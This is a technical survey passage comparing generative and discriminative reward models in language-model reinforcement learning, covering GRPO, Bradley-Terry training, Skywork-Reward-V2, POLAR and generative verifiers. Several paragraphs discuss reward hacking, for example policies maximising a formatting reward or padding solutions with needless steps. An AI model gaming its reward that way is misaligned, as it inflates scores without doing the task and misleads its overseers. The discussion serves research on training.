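# Generative and discriminative reward models in reinforcement learning of language models

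## How a reward trains a language model

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Most of its training consists of predicting existing text. Developers then usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and another process gives each one a score, called the reward. The training procedure adjusts the network so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Sometimes a short program can compute the reward, for instance by comparing the model's answer with a known correct one. When no program can, developers often use a second neural network, called a reward model.

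A discriminative reward model outputs a number directly. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its judgement as text, often with reasoning first, and the training system extracts a number from that text. People often claim that generative models suit tasks with no checkable answer, and that discriminative models train a language model more precisely because they can score a response piece by piece. Both claims are about what the trained model learns, so they depend on how training turns a score into a change in that model's weights, a process that is the same for both kinds of reward model.

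### From a score to an update

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the training loop. The language model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt and samples a response, or rollout. The reward source scores the rollout, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights slightly. This cycle repeats, often over thousands of batches. A rollout can also be a whole task attempt, such as a session in which the policy queries a search engine several times before it answers. *CriticSearch* (2025) uses this kind of training and masks out the search engine's results, so that only the tokens the policy wrote count toward the update.

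The update itself is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $J$ for the average reward it earns. The token at position $t$ is $a_t$, the prompt plus everything written before that token is $s_t$, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives the token. The gradient on the right is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. The advantage $A_t$, which multiplies this gradient, measures how much better the output did than a baseline. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the advantage's size determines how strong the effect is.

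The reward enters this formula only as a number. No derivative passes through the reward source, so the same update works whether the number comes from a script that runs unit tests, a network's scalar output, or a paragraph ending in "7 out of 10".

Training subtracts a baseline from each reward because raw rewards make poor multipliers. Suppose two answers earn 0.8 and 0.9. Multiplying by those rewards pushes up the probability of both answers, the worse one nearly as strongly as the better. Subtracting a baseline of 0.85 first makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. Lambert shows that a baseline that does not depend on the sampled token leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can reduce the noise in gradient estimates, which matters when each update uses a small set of rollouts. Classic set-ups also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model,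 measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training runs on reasoning problems now often omit this penalty.

### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most early work of this kind, gets its baseline from a critic, an additional network that reads the response so far and predicts the reward still to come. If the critic predicts 0.3 before a token and 0.8 after it, that token gets an advantage of about 0.5, even though the reward source scored only the finished response. PPO also limits how far a single batch can move the policy. Once a token's probability changes by more than a set fraction (often 20 percent) in the direction the advantage favors, that token stops contributing to the gradient.

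The critic is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, notes that it is typically about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to train well, since it must make a prediction at every token while usually only the last one carries a score. DeepSeek's alternative, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), has no critic. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt (64 of them in DeepSeek's own run) and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

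$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If four answers to one problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. Training therefore makes a false start in the first answer more likely, along with the rest of that answer, and makes correct algebra in the second less likely if a mistake follows it. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an output caused its success or failure, and GRPO in this basic form does little to address it. Over many rollouts, the errors partly average out. DeepSeek also tried a variant in which a reward model scores each step, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it.

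Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58, so a rare success affects the policy more than a common one. Lambert describes this as a bias toward prompts where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, but this weakens the signal from hard problems that the policy solves only occasionally. The division also erases the absolute size of the gaps between rewards. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 yield the same advantages as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. This is harmless when the reward is a right-or-wrong check, but if a reward model's scores are noisy in the second decimal place, the noise can affect training as much as a real difference in quality.

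If all four rewards are equal, each equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these "silent groups". They are common. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) reports 3,282 silent groups out of 20,832, about 16 percent, in training a model that rates image quality. For the document-ranking system in *Re³Rank* (2026), the share was 73 percent over the full pool of prompts, most of which the policy already handled well, and 18 percent once the researchers kept only the harder prompts.

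Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University proposed a remedy in *DAPO* (2025), which is to keep sampling until the batch contains only prompts with both right and wrong answers. Adding this as the last of several changes raised their model's score on a set of competition problems from 42 to 50. In the image-quality experiments, however, the same method needed 1.87 times as many rollouts and lengthened training by about 40 percent, and the team went back to plain GRPO.

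### Tasks with and without a checkable answer

A verifiable task is one whose result can be checked against a known answer or by running a test. In *DAPO*, for example, the reward is +1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known one and −1 otherwise. Programs are bad at recognizing that two messy expressions are equal, so *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite each problem to have an integer answer. A problem whose answer was $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$ became one that asks for $a+b+c$. For code, the checker runs tests, which cover only the requirements that somebody thought to test.

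A script cannot check an essay against a correct answer, so a person or a model has to judge it, and people are far too slow to score every rollout. *Writing-Zero* (2025) treats writing as a standard example of a non-verifiable task. Many tasks are only partly verifiable. For example, a program could check the figures in a research summary but could not assess its emphasis.

The policy trains on the measured reward, which has errors whatever its source. Reward hacking means exploiting those errors to raise the reward without doing the task better. Some definitions, such as the one in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), cover only cases where the measured reward rises while true quality falls. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats that pattern as an operational sign of trouble, but points out that an exploit can also raise the score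 without changing quality. The broader definition covers both cases.

Rewards checked by a program also have this problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reward with one part for a correct answer and another for putting the answer in a box. On problems too hard for the policy, the formatting reward rises to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. This happens because GRPO compares the rewards of answers within a group. If all the answers are wrong, they get the same correctness reward, so the policy can learn only from differences in formatting.

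### Selection is an easier test than training

A reward model can also be used without training the policy further. In best-of-N selection, an already trained policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. Researchers often evaluate reward models this way because it takes much less compute than a training run, but the results only partly predict how well a reward model will work in training.

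Selection demands less of the reward model than training does, because it uses only the ranking of the candidates, all of which come from the unchanged policy. Wahi cites an upper bound of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ on the KL divergence of the selected outputs from that policy's usual ones, where $n$ is the number of samples. For 16 samples, the bound is about 1.8. Training has no such fixed limit. Over thousands of updates, it can make the policy often produce outputs that the original would almost never have written, and that the reward model has therefore never had to score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that people judged best-of-N and PPO summaries to be similar in quality at the same average reward, but that PPO had moved further from the starting model to reach that reward.

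*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can rank outputs perfectly and still train a policy slowly. The experiment treated one strong reward model as the truth and used a copy that ranked every pair of outputs the same way but with smaller gaps between scores. The copy is a perfect scorer for best-of-N. But when it was used for training, true reward rose significantly more slowly than with reward models that ranked only 59 to 66 percent of the policy's own output pairs correctly but separated them more widely. Smaller gaps produce smaller advantages, which make the policy gradient updates smaller. The effect may be weaker in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, unlike the algorithm in the experiment. Accuracy still mattered over longer training, because true reward leveled off sooner with the less accurate models and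 could fall as reward hacking set in.

Larger comparisons mostly point the same way. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of reward-model accuracy, tested 113 reward models on picking the best of 16 responses and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and results on this task. When they trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models, the relationship largely disappeared. Reward models with middling and good scores trained about equally good policies, and top scorers built from a different base model than the policy often did not help at all. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that, in mathematics, reward models that were strong at selection sometimes led to worse training results than a plain correctness check, because the policy learned to earn reward by repeating correct but unnecessary steps.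 By contrast, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.77 between its offline tests and human preferences for the policies after training. Tests that don't involve training are therefore informative, but only a training run can show whether a reward model that selects well also trains a good policy.

### Two questions about any judgement

Judgements differ in how they are produced and what they cover. The network may output a score directly, or it may write text from which the system extracts one. The judgement may cover the whole response, one turn (a single move by an agent before the user or a tool replies), one step of reasoning, or one token. A single reward for the whole attempt is an outcome reward, and separate rewards for its parts are dense rewards. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey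 of some 250 papers, treats how a judgement is produced and what it covers as independent axes. It reviews the named systems in the table (Con-J, PQM, R-PRM and Q-RM); the other entries each describe a type of design.

| Unit judged | Score read off the network | Judgement written as text |
|---|---|---|
| Response | A preference model that gives one score after the last token | Con-J: states which response is better and explains why |
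| Turn | A network that gives a score after each action of an agent | A language model that reads the agent's log and writes a verdict on each action |
| Step | PQM: a value for each step of a solution | R-PRM: a written assessment of each step |
| Token | Q-RM: a value for each token | A critique that quotes the faulty words, which the system converts into penalties on those tokens |

A reward model can therefore be both generative and dense, like R-PRM, or neither, like the ordinary preference model in the top left cell. The form of a judgement and its unit are easy to confuse because the form limits how small a unit is practical. A network can output a number at every token in a single pass over the text, but writing a reasoned opinion on every token would take far longer than writing the response did. Any experiment that compares a written verdict on a whole response with a discriminative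 model's token-by-token scores changes both the form and the unit, so either could cause a difference in the trained policies.

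## Discriminative reward models

A discriminative reward model begins as an ordinary pretrained language model. At every token of a text, such a network computes a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that encodes the text up to that point. A language model's output layer converts the hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. To build a reward model, developers swap that layer for a scalar head, a small linear layer with a single output:

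$$r_\theta(x, y) = w^\top h_T + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $h_T$ the hidden state at the response's last token, and $w$ and $b$ are learned weights. The last token is the usual choice because the network processes text from left to right, so only the final hidden state can reflect the whole response. The head is tiny, and training normally adjusts the network beneath it too. Scoring takes one forward pass, a single run of the prompt and response through the network, and generates no text. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes this as the default architecture.

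### Learning from preferences

Most such models learn from pairs of responses to one prompt, with a label for the one that a person or another model preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts the two scores into a probability that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

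$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap of 1.5 gives a probability $P$ of about 0.82 and a loss of about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be about 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. The gradient on each score has size $1 - P$, so it is more than four times as large when the scores are swapped.

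If raters prefer one sort of answer to another 82 percent of the time, a reward gap of 1.5 between them minimizes the average loss. The gap therefore reflects how consistently raters agreed, which can differ from how much better the answer is, because everyone may agree on a trivial improvement. Meta's Llama 2 team added a margin to the loss for pairs with a strong preference, but Lambert notes that the Llama 3 team dropped it because the benefit shrank at larger scale.

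The loss also never reaches zero, so a network that has memorized a pair can still lower it by widening the gap between the two scores. Developers usually go through the data only once to limit this overfitting, but in training experiments by Malik and colleagues, eight of the eighteen best reward models had been trained on the data twice.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

The other main objective needs no pairs. Each response has a label $z$, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The same S-shaped function turns the response's own score into a probability of being correct, $p = 1/(1+e^{-r})$, and training minimizes the cross-entropy:

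$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[z \log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Lambert calls a model trained to predict whether a response is correct an outcome reward model. A score of 2.0 from such a model means a probability of 0.88 that the response is correct. The loss is then 0.13 if the response is correct and 2.13 if it is wrong. Labels usually come from tasks with known answers, and the trained model can then score responses to problems without a reference answer. Many versions apply the label at every token instead of only at the end. The loss defines the category, so a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer is still a preference model.

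### Why preference scores do not compare across prompts

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two scores. Raising both scores in the example by 100, to 102.0 and 100.5, leaves the probability at 0.82 and the loss at 0.20. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. If each training pair compares two responses to the same prompt, the loss does not determine these constants, though they are unlikely to vary wildly because one network scores all prompts.

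A score of 3.0 for a recipe and 1.0 for a legal summary therefore doesn't show that the recipe is the better response. A rule such as "keep every response that scores above 2" is unreliable for the same reason, and the average score can rise during training just because the mix of prompts changed. The offset does little harm to the policy update itself. GRPO removes it exactly by subtracting the group mean. In PPO, the critic has to learn the offset, which adds noise to the advantages until it does.

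Cross-entropy scores have a fixed zero point, since a score of 0 means an even chance of being correct for any prompt. How well they compare across prompts in practice depends on how accurate the probabilities are. Preference data could also determine the offsets between prompts if some pairs compared responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that neither objective requires pairs to share a prompt. If scores follow a bell curve, as the paper assumes, cross-prompt pairs also differ more in quality on average, which makes the labels more reliable. However, a rater would have to judge, for example, whether a poem answers its prompt better than a program answers a different one.

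### What a single pass gains and loses

The most obvious advantage of discriminative reward models is efficiency. They process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel, whereas a reasoning judge must write its assessment one token at a time. A training run may need millions of scores, so this difference can determine which reward models are practical. Scores are also repeatable, apart from small numerical differences caused by hardware. Because they are continuous, two responses rarely tie, so GRPO rarely encounters a group with identical rewards, which would provide no learning signal. However, GRPO's normalization can magnify noise in the scores. The algorithm can also use the scores directly, without conversion.

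The same design has drawbacks. A scalar model gives no written reasons that a developer could inspect to learn why a response scored 1.3. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object in *Skill-RM* that scalar models compress complex evidence into opaque scores. Running a scalar model again also adds no information, because it returns the same score, including any error. With a generative model, a developer can sample several written judgements and take a majority vote.

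Of the constraints on scalar reward models, their fixed amount of computation may limit quality the most. Checking a proof or counting the letters in a sentence is easier with intermediate results written down, but a scalar model must do all the work in one pass. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, argue that such models therefore leave much of the base model's ability unused. They trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same preference dataset. The generative model ranked responses clearly better on two benchmarks. Most of its lead disappeared when each model supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the way the generative model's verdict was converted to a number. The lead in ranking may come partly from extra information, because the dataset included written human rationales,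 which a generative model can learn from and a Bradley-Terry loss ignores.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: more and cleaner preferences

Much of the recent progress in scalar models has come from data, without changes to the architecture or loss. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after curation. They trained models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

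Curation had two stages. In the first, fewer than 20 annotators spent about nine months checking pairs under a strict protocol, using search engines and language models. Language models labeled further pairs, guided by similar examples that the annotators had already checked. The team trained a reward model on the machine-labeled pairs, tested it on the human-checked ones, and looked for new pairs similar to those the model got wrong. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. The second stage was automated. Its main filter kept a pair only if the original label agreed with a reward model trained on human-checked data and with either the best model from the first stage or the language-model judges.

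Adding more data did little without curation. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a separate test of a single round, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average benchmark score, and human curation added 2.3. Language models still labeled much of the final data, so the scalar model partly learned a compressed form of other models' written judgements.

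Liu and colleagues also tested their reward models in reinforcement learning, with good results. They started from a Llama 3.1 8B model that had been fine-tuned on example answers and averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks, all graded by language models. Training against the previous Skywork 8B reward model lowered the average to 31.6, while training against the new 8B reward model raised it to 40.9, slightly above the 40.2 of Meta's own chat version. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B rose from 40.0 to 45.9 with the older reward model and to 52.3 with the new one, although the reward model was based on Llama. Malik and colleagues had seen poor results from a smaller mismatch, in which the reward model and policy were trained from the same Llama base model in different ways, so a mismatch evidently does not always lead to poor results. The experiment used only scalar reward models.

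### POLAR: learning to tell policies apart

Human preferences are expensive even with machine help. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, propose a pretraining task, POLAR, that needs none. It starts from a known result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the starting policy and $\pi^*$ the best policy under the reward and the penalty together, then

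$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Apart from that offset, a reward function amounts to a description of how the target policy's probabilities differ from the starting policy's. A network that is good at detecting differences between policies might therefore be a good starting point for a reward model.

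The pretraining task follows this idea loosely. The system draws two language models at random from a pool of 184 and gives both the opening of a text. The first model writes two continuations, one as a reference and one as a positive example, and the second writes a negative example. The reward model takes the reference and a candidate and outputs a scalar, and a Bradley-Terry loss trains it to score the positive example above the negative one. Quality enters only in a second stage, in which people rank three responses to a prompt. The best response becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. The larger version has 7 billion parameters and was pretrained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which took 912 GPUs a little over a week.

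POLAR needs a reference answer for every prompt and rewards the policy for coming close to it. Dou and colleagues trained four policies with PPO and averaged their results over 20 benchmarks. The strongest conventional reward model in the comparison was WorldPM, with 72 billion parameters.

| Policy | Before training | WorldPM 72B | POLAR 1.8B | POLAR 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.5 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
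| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.5 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

The conventional models scored responses without a reference during this training, so the table does not isolate the effect of the new pretraining. In an ablation on the InternLM3 policy, a 7B reward model with neither the pretraining nor references brought the policy to 59.7. References alone raised this to 60.8, and both together raised it to 63.2, so pretraining accounts for most of the difference. Training the policy to imitate the references directly left it at 56.4, where it began, so the references do not explain the gain by themselves.

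On preference tests, POLAR 7B was 81.0 percent accurate on science and engineering questions and 85.5 percent accurate on creative writing, compared with 54.8 and 57.9 percent for the best baseline in each category. Each test supplied the top-ranked response as a reference and measured whether the model scored the second-best response above the third. POLAR's second training stage used the same format, so the reinforcement learning results are better evidence. The 1.8B and 7B versions had similar accuracy on the preference tests, but in reinforcement learning the Llama policy trained with the 7B version scored 3.6 points higher.

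The need for references limits where POLAR applies. Writing good ones costs money, and standard benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 do not provide them.

### Where scalar models stand on current benchmarks

In five of RewardBench 2's six domains, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. The sixth tests whether a model gives several equally correct answers similar scores, all higher than those of the wrong answers. When Malik and colleagues released the benchmark in mid-2025, the best generative and discriminative models scored almost the same. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a judge, scored 77.2, and the best scalar model scored 76.7. Within weeks, the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 reached 84.1. An experimental version reached 86.5 after its developers added the preference pairs they had discarded, with the labels reversed.

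A year later, that model was still near the top. Chen and colleagues built Skill-RM, a judge that uses rubrics and runs checking tools before giving a verdict, and compared it with several kinds of earlier reward models. The table compares Skill-RM with Skywork-Reward-V2, RRM-32B (a reasoning model trained as a judge) and the general model underlying Skill-RM. IF-RewardBench tests whether a model can rank responses by how well they follow explicit instructions. Its score is a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance.

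| Reward model | Type | RewardBench 2 | IF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Scalar | 84.1 | 0.13 |
| RRM-32B | Reasoning judge | 70.1 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | General model prompted as a judge | 81.1 | 0.41 |
| Skill-RM (Qwen3.5-27B) | Judge with rubrics and tools | 85.0 | 0.52 |

On RewardBench 2, an 8B scalar model scores within a point of a judge that has more than three times as many parameters and uses a much slower procedure, and the experimental version scores higher than the judge. However, the comparison leaves out the strongest current judges. Its only closed models are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. The benchmark, by Malik and colleagues, is also not yet saturated, according to a Stanford database that has results for 188 models on it.

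Scalar models look weak at instruction following. Skywork-Reward-V2's lowest domain score on RewardBench 2 is 66.2, in precise instruction following, which has prompts such as "Answer without the letter u". RRM-32B, which writes out its reasoning instead of judging in a single forward pass, does even worse on IF-RewardBench. The models that score high on that benchmark are recent general models, so the strength of the base model may matter as much as the form of the judgement.

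Results on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can recognize the correct answer to hard questions, indicate more clearly what reasoning adds. Liu and colleagues compared their 8B scalar model with OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its highest effort setting. The scalar model scored higher on knowledge (76.6 to 67.5) and mathematics (89.3 to 87.5), but lower on reasoning problems (75.5 to 89.8) and code (78.6 to 100). At low effort, o3-mini's overall score fell from 86.2 to 74.8, below the scalar model's 80.0.

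## Generative reward models

A generative reward model keeps the output layer that a discriminative model discards, so it can still write text. The simplest kind, known as LLM-as-a-judge, needs no further training. A developer gives an ordinary language model the task, one or more responses and some grading instructions, and a program extracts the verdict from the model's output. Training a judge usually improves it, and much of the research since 2024 has been about how to train judges and whether writing out reasoning before the verdict makes up for the fixed computation of a single forward pass.

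### Verification as next-token prediction

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, provided the starting point for much of this work. Their verifiers, called GenRM, decide whether a solution to a problem is correct. The prompt contains a problem $x$, a solution $y$ and the question $I$, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The simplest score is the probability that the model assigns to the token "Yes":

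$$r_{\text{direct}} = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

Training uses ordinary next-token prediction. After a correct solution the right next token is "Yes", and after a wrong one it is "No". For the second score, the model first writes a chain of reasoning $v$ about the solution and then answers the same question:

$$r_{\text{reasoned}} = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v, I)$$

This score depends on which chain the model happens to sample, so the third score averages over $K$ of them:

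$$r_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i, I)$$

Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities and counts no votes. They set $K$ to 32.

To learn to reason about solutions, the verifier needs examples of good checking. Filtering model-written checks by their verdict would let through much bad reasoning, because guessing gets a yes-or-no verdict right half the time. For grade-school mathematics, Zhang and colleagues therefore showed Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro a reference solution beside the one it had to check. The reference was any model-written solution that reached the known answer, and it made it easier for Gemini to point to the step where the other solution went wrong. The team still discarded checks with the wrong verdict. The verifier never saw the references in training or in use, so it had to learn to find errors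 without them. Verifiers trained on checks written without references performed worse.

A verifier that reasons before scoring can catch errors that a discriminative verifier misses. In one test problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He pays $10 a month for Netflix, and Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, with 20 percent off for taking both. The pair costs $16, so Tim pays $26 in all and saves $34. The solution under review overlooked the word "each", priced the pair at $8 and concluded that Tim saves $42. The rest of its arithmetic is consistent and it reads well. A discriminative verifier gave it a 0.999 probability of being correct. The reasoning verifier calculated the price of the pair as $16 and marked the step as wrong. Its score, averaged over sampled chains of reasoning, was 0.0015. The gap was smaller for a competition problem whose solution contained an algebra slip.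 The reasoning verifier's averaged score was 0.438, against 0.827 from the discriminative verifier, which suggests that many of the sampled chains missed the error.

The main results come from best-of-N selection, with the reasoning verifier choosing among Gemini's solutions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, this raised the share solved from 73 to 93.4 percent. On the harder MATH problems, the share rose from 28 to 44.6 percent, although the verifier had trained only on grade-school math. The paper leaves reinforcement learning with the verifier's scores to future work.

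The starting figures of 73 and 28 percent are also for a single unselected solution, so the gains include what any competent verifier would add. The advantage over a discriminative verifier was smaller, ranging from 0.5 points on elementary problems to 3.5 on abstract algebra across four sets of mathematics questions from the MMLU benchmark. The direct "Yes" score did about as well as the discriminative verifier or slightly better, so most of the improvement came from the reasoning. The reasoning took a lot of compute because the verifier wrote 32 checks of every candidate solution.

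### Inside and outside the training data

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, asked the same question about preferences. They trained several reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the same pairs, including a Bradley-Terry model, a direct-verdict judge and a reasoning judge. The direct-verdict judge reads two responses and outputs only a token that names the better one. The reasoning judge sampled chains of reasoning about each pair, then learned from them through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. This training made chains that ended in the right verdict more likely relative to chains that ended in the wrong one.

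The team tested each model on unseen pairs from its own training dataset and on RewardBench (the predecessor of RewardBench 2), whose prompts come from other sources. After training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat preferences, all three models scored 73 to 74 percent on unseen pairs from that dataset. On RewardBench, the reasoning judge scored 81.9 percent, the direct-verdict judge scored 78.9 percent, and the Bradley-Terry model scored lower than both.

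The difference was much larger after training on UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. On unseen pairs from that dataset, the Bradley-Terry model scored about 94 percent and the reasoning judge 90.2. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, however, the reasoning judge scored 87.2 percent, the direct-verdict judge 70.8, and the Bradley-Terry model below chance. The original Llama model, prompted to reason about the same questions, scored 76.6 percent. Training without reasoning had therefore taught the other two models patterns that did not carry over to new prompts.

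Voting explains part of this. The reasoning judge's scores are majority votes over 32 samples, and voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench after UltraFeedback training. With a single judgement, it would have scored about the same as the direct-verdict judge in that test. The gap after UltraInteract training is too large for voting to explain. Dataset size matters too. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs, while Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million. With that much variety in its training data, a scalar model should get fewer prompts unlike those it was trained on.

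Mahan and colleagues also trained a judge on reasoning that a model wrote after seeing the correct verdict. The judge did well on unseen pairs from the training dataset but scored below the untrained Llama on RewardBench. They attribute this to the reasoning being different from what the judge would write by itself, which makes the judge stray from what it learned when tasks are unfamiliar. The kind of hint may also matter, because Zhang's reference solutions helped a model find an error, while a verdict alone gives it only a conclusion to justify.

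### DeepSeek-GRM: principles, critiques and scores

Zhang's verifier answered a definite question, but a judge of open-ended responses must first determine what a good response to the particular request would be. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built this step into DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge based on Google's Gemma 2. For each query, the judge writes principles, which are criteria suited to the query and the responses. It then critiques the responses against those principles and ends with a score from 1 to 10 for each response, which a program extracts. A prompt can contain one or more responses.

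A preliminary test suggested that models do not reliably write good principles unaided. On RewardBench's subset of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1 percent without principles, 75.9 percent with its own, and 77.8 percent when the researchers kept only principles that had led to the correct ranking. Gemma 2 scored 59.1, 64.0 and 68.0 percent under the same three conditions. A judge in actual use could not apply this filter, because it requires knowing the correct ranking, but the test shows that better principles lead to better judgments.

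The training method, self-principled critique tuning, has two stages. In the first, a model writes several judgements of each training item, and the researchers fine-tune the judge on the judgements that rank the responses correctly. They drop items that the model always gets right. Some prompts reveal the best response as a hint, but the model then sometimes skips the critical analysis, especially on reasoning tasks.

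The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, with the judge as the policy. In each rollout, the judge writes principles, critiques and scores. The reward is +1 if the response labelled best gets strictly the highest score, and −1 otherwise. When there is only one response, its score must match its known grade. Because the reward depends only on the scores, the principles and critiques improve only if better ones lead to correct scores more often. Removing them lowered the judge's average score across four benchmarks from 69.9 to 67.5.

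In use, the judge can assess the same responses many times, in shuffled order, and the system adds up the scores. Because each run produces new principles, the total reflects more criteria than a single judgement would. It also gives a finer scale, since 32 scores from 1 to 10 can total anything from 32 to 320. Some runs are poor, so a second model, the meta reward model, estimates whether each run's ranking is correct, and the system counts only the half it rates higher. The meta reward model is itself a discriminative reward model with a scalar output, trained on correct and incorrect judgements.

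Liu and colleagues also used all the suitable training data to train two scalar models from Gemma 2, a standard Bradley-Terry model and PairRM, which compares two responses directly. The table includes both parts of PPE, the offline tests from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. One part uses human preferences and the other uses questions with checkable answers. RMB tests judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

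| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| PairRM | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements with filter | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

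When DeepSeek-GRM generates only one judgement, its lead comes entirely from RMB. It averages 70.2 over the other three columns, about two points less than either scalar model. On questions with checkable answers, both scalar models score higher than DeepSeek-GRM even when it uses 32 filtered judgements. This is surprising, because working through a problem in writing should help most on such questions. One likely reason is that DeepSeek-GRM's base model had no special training in long reasoning.

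### Judges trained to reason at length

Two papers from May 2025 trained judges with the method used for reasoning models. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) started from models already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. The judge compared two responses, reasoning at any length before naming the better one. GRPO trained it with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one, regardless of the reasoning. The paper used no examples of how to reason about a comparison. Of the 420,000 training pairs, 180,000 came from problems with verifiable answers and paired a correct response with an incorrect one.

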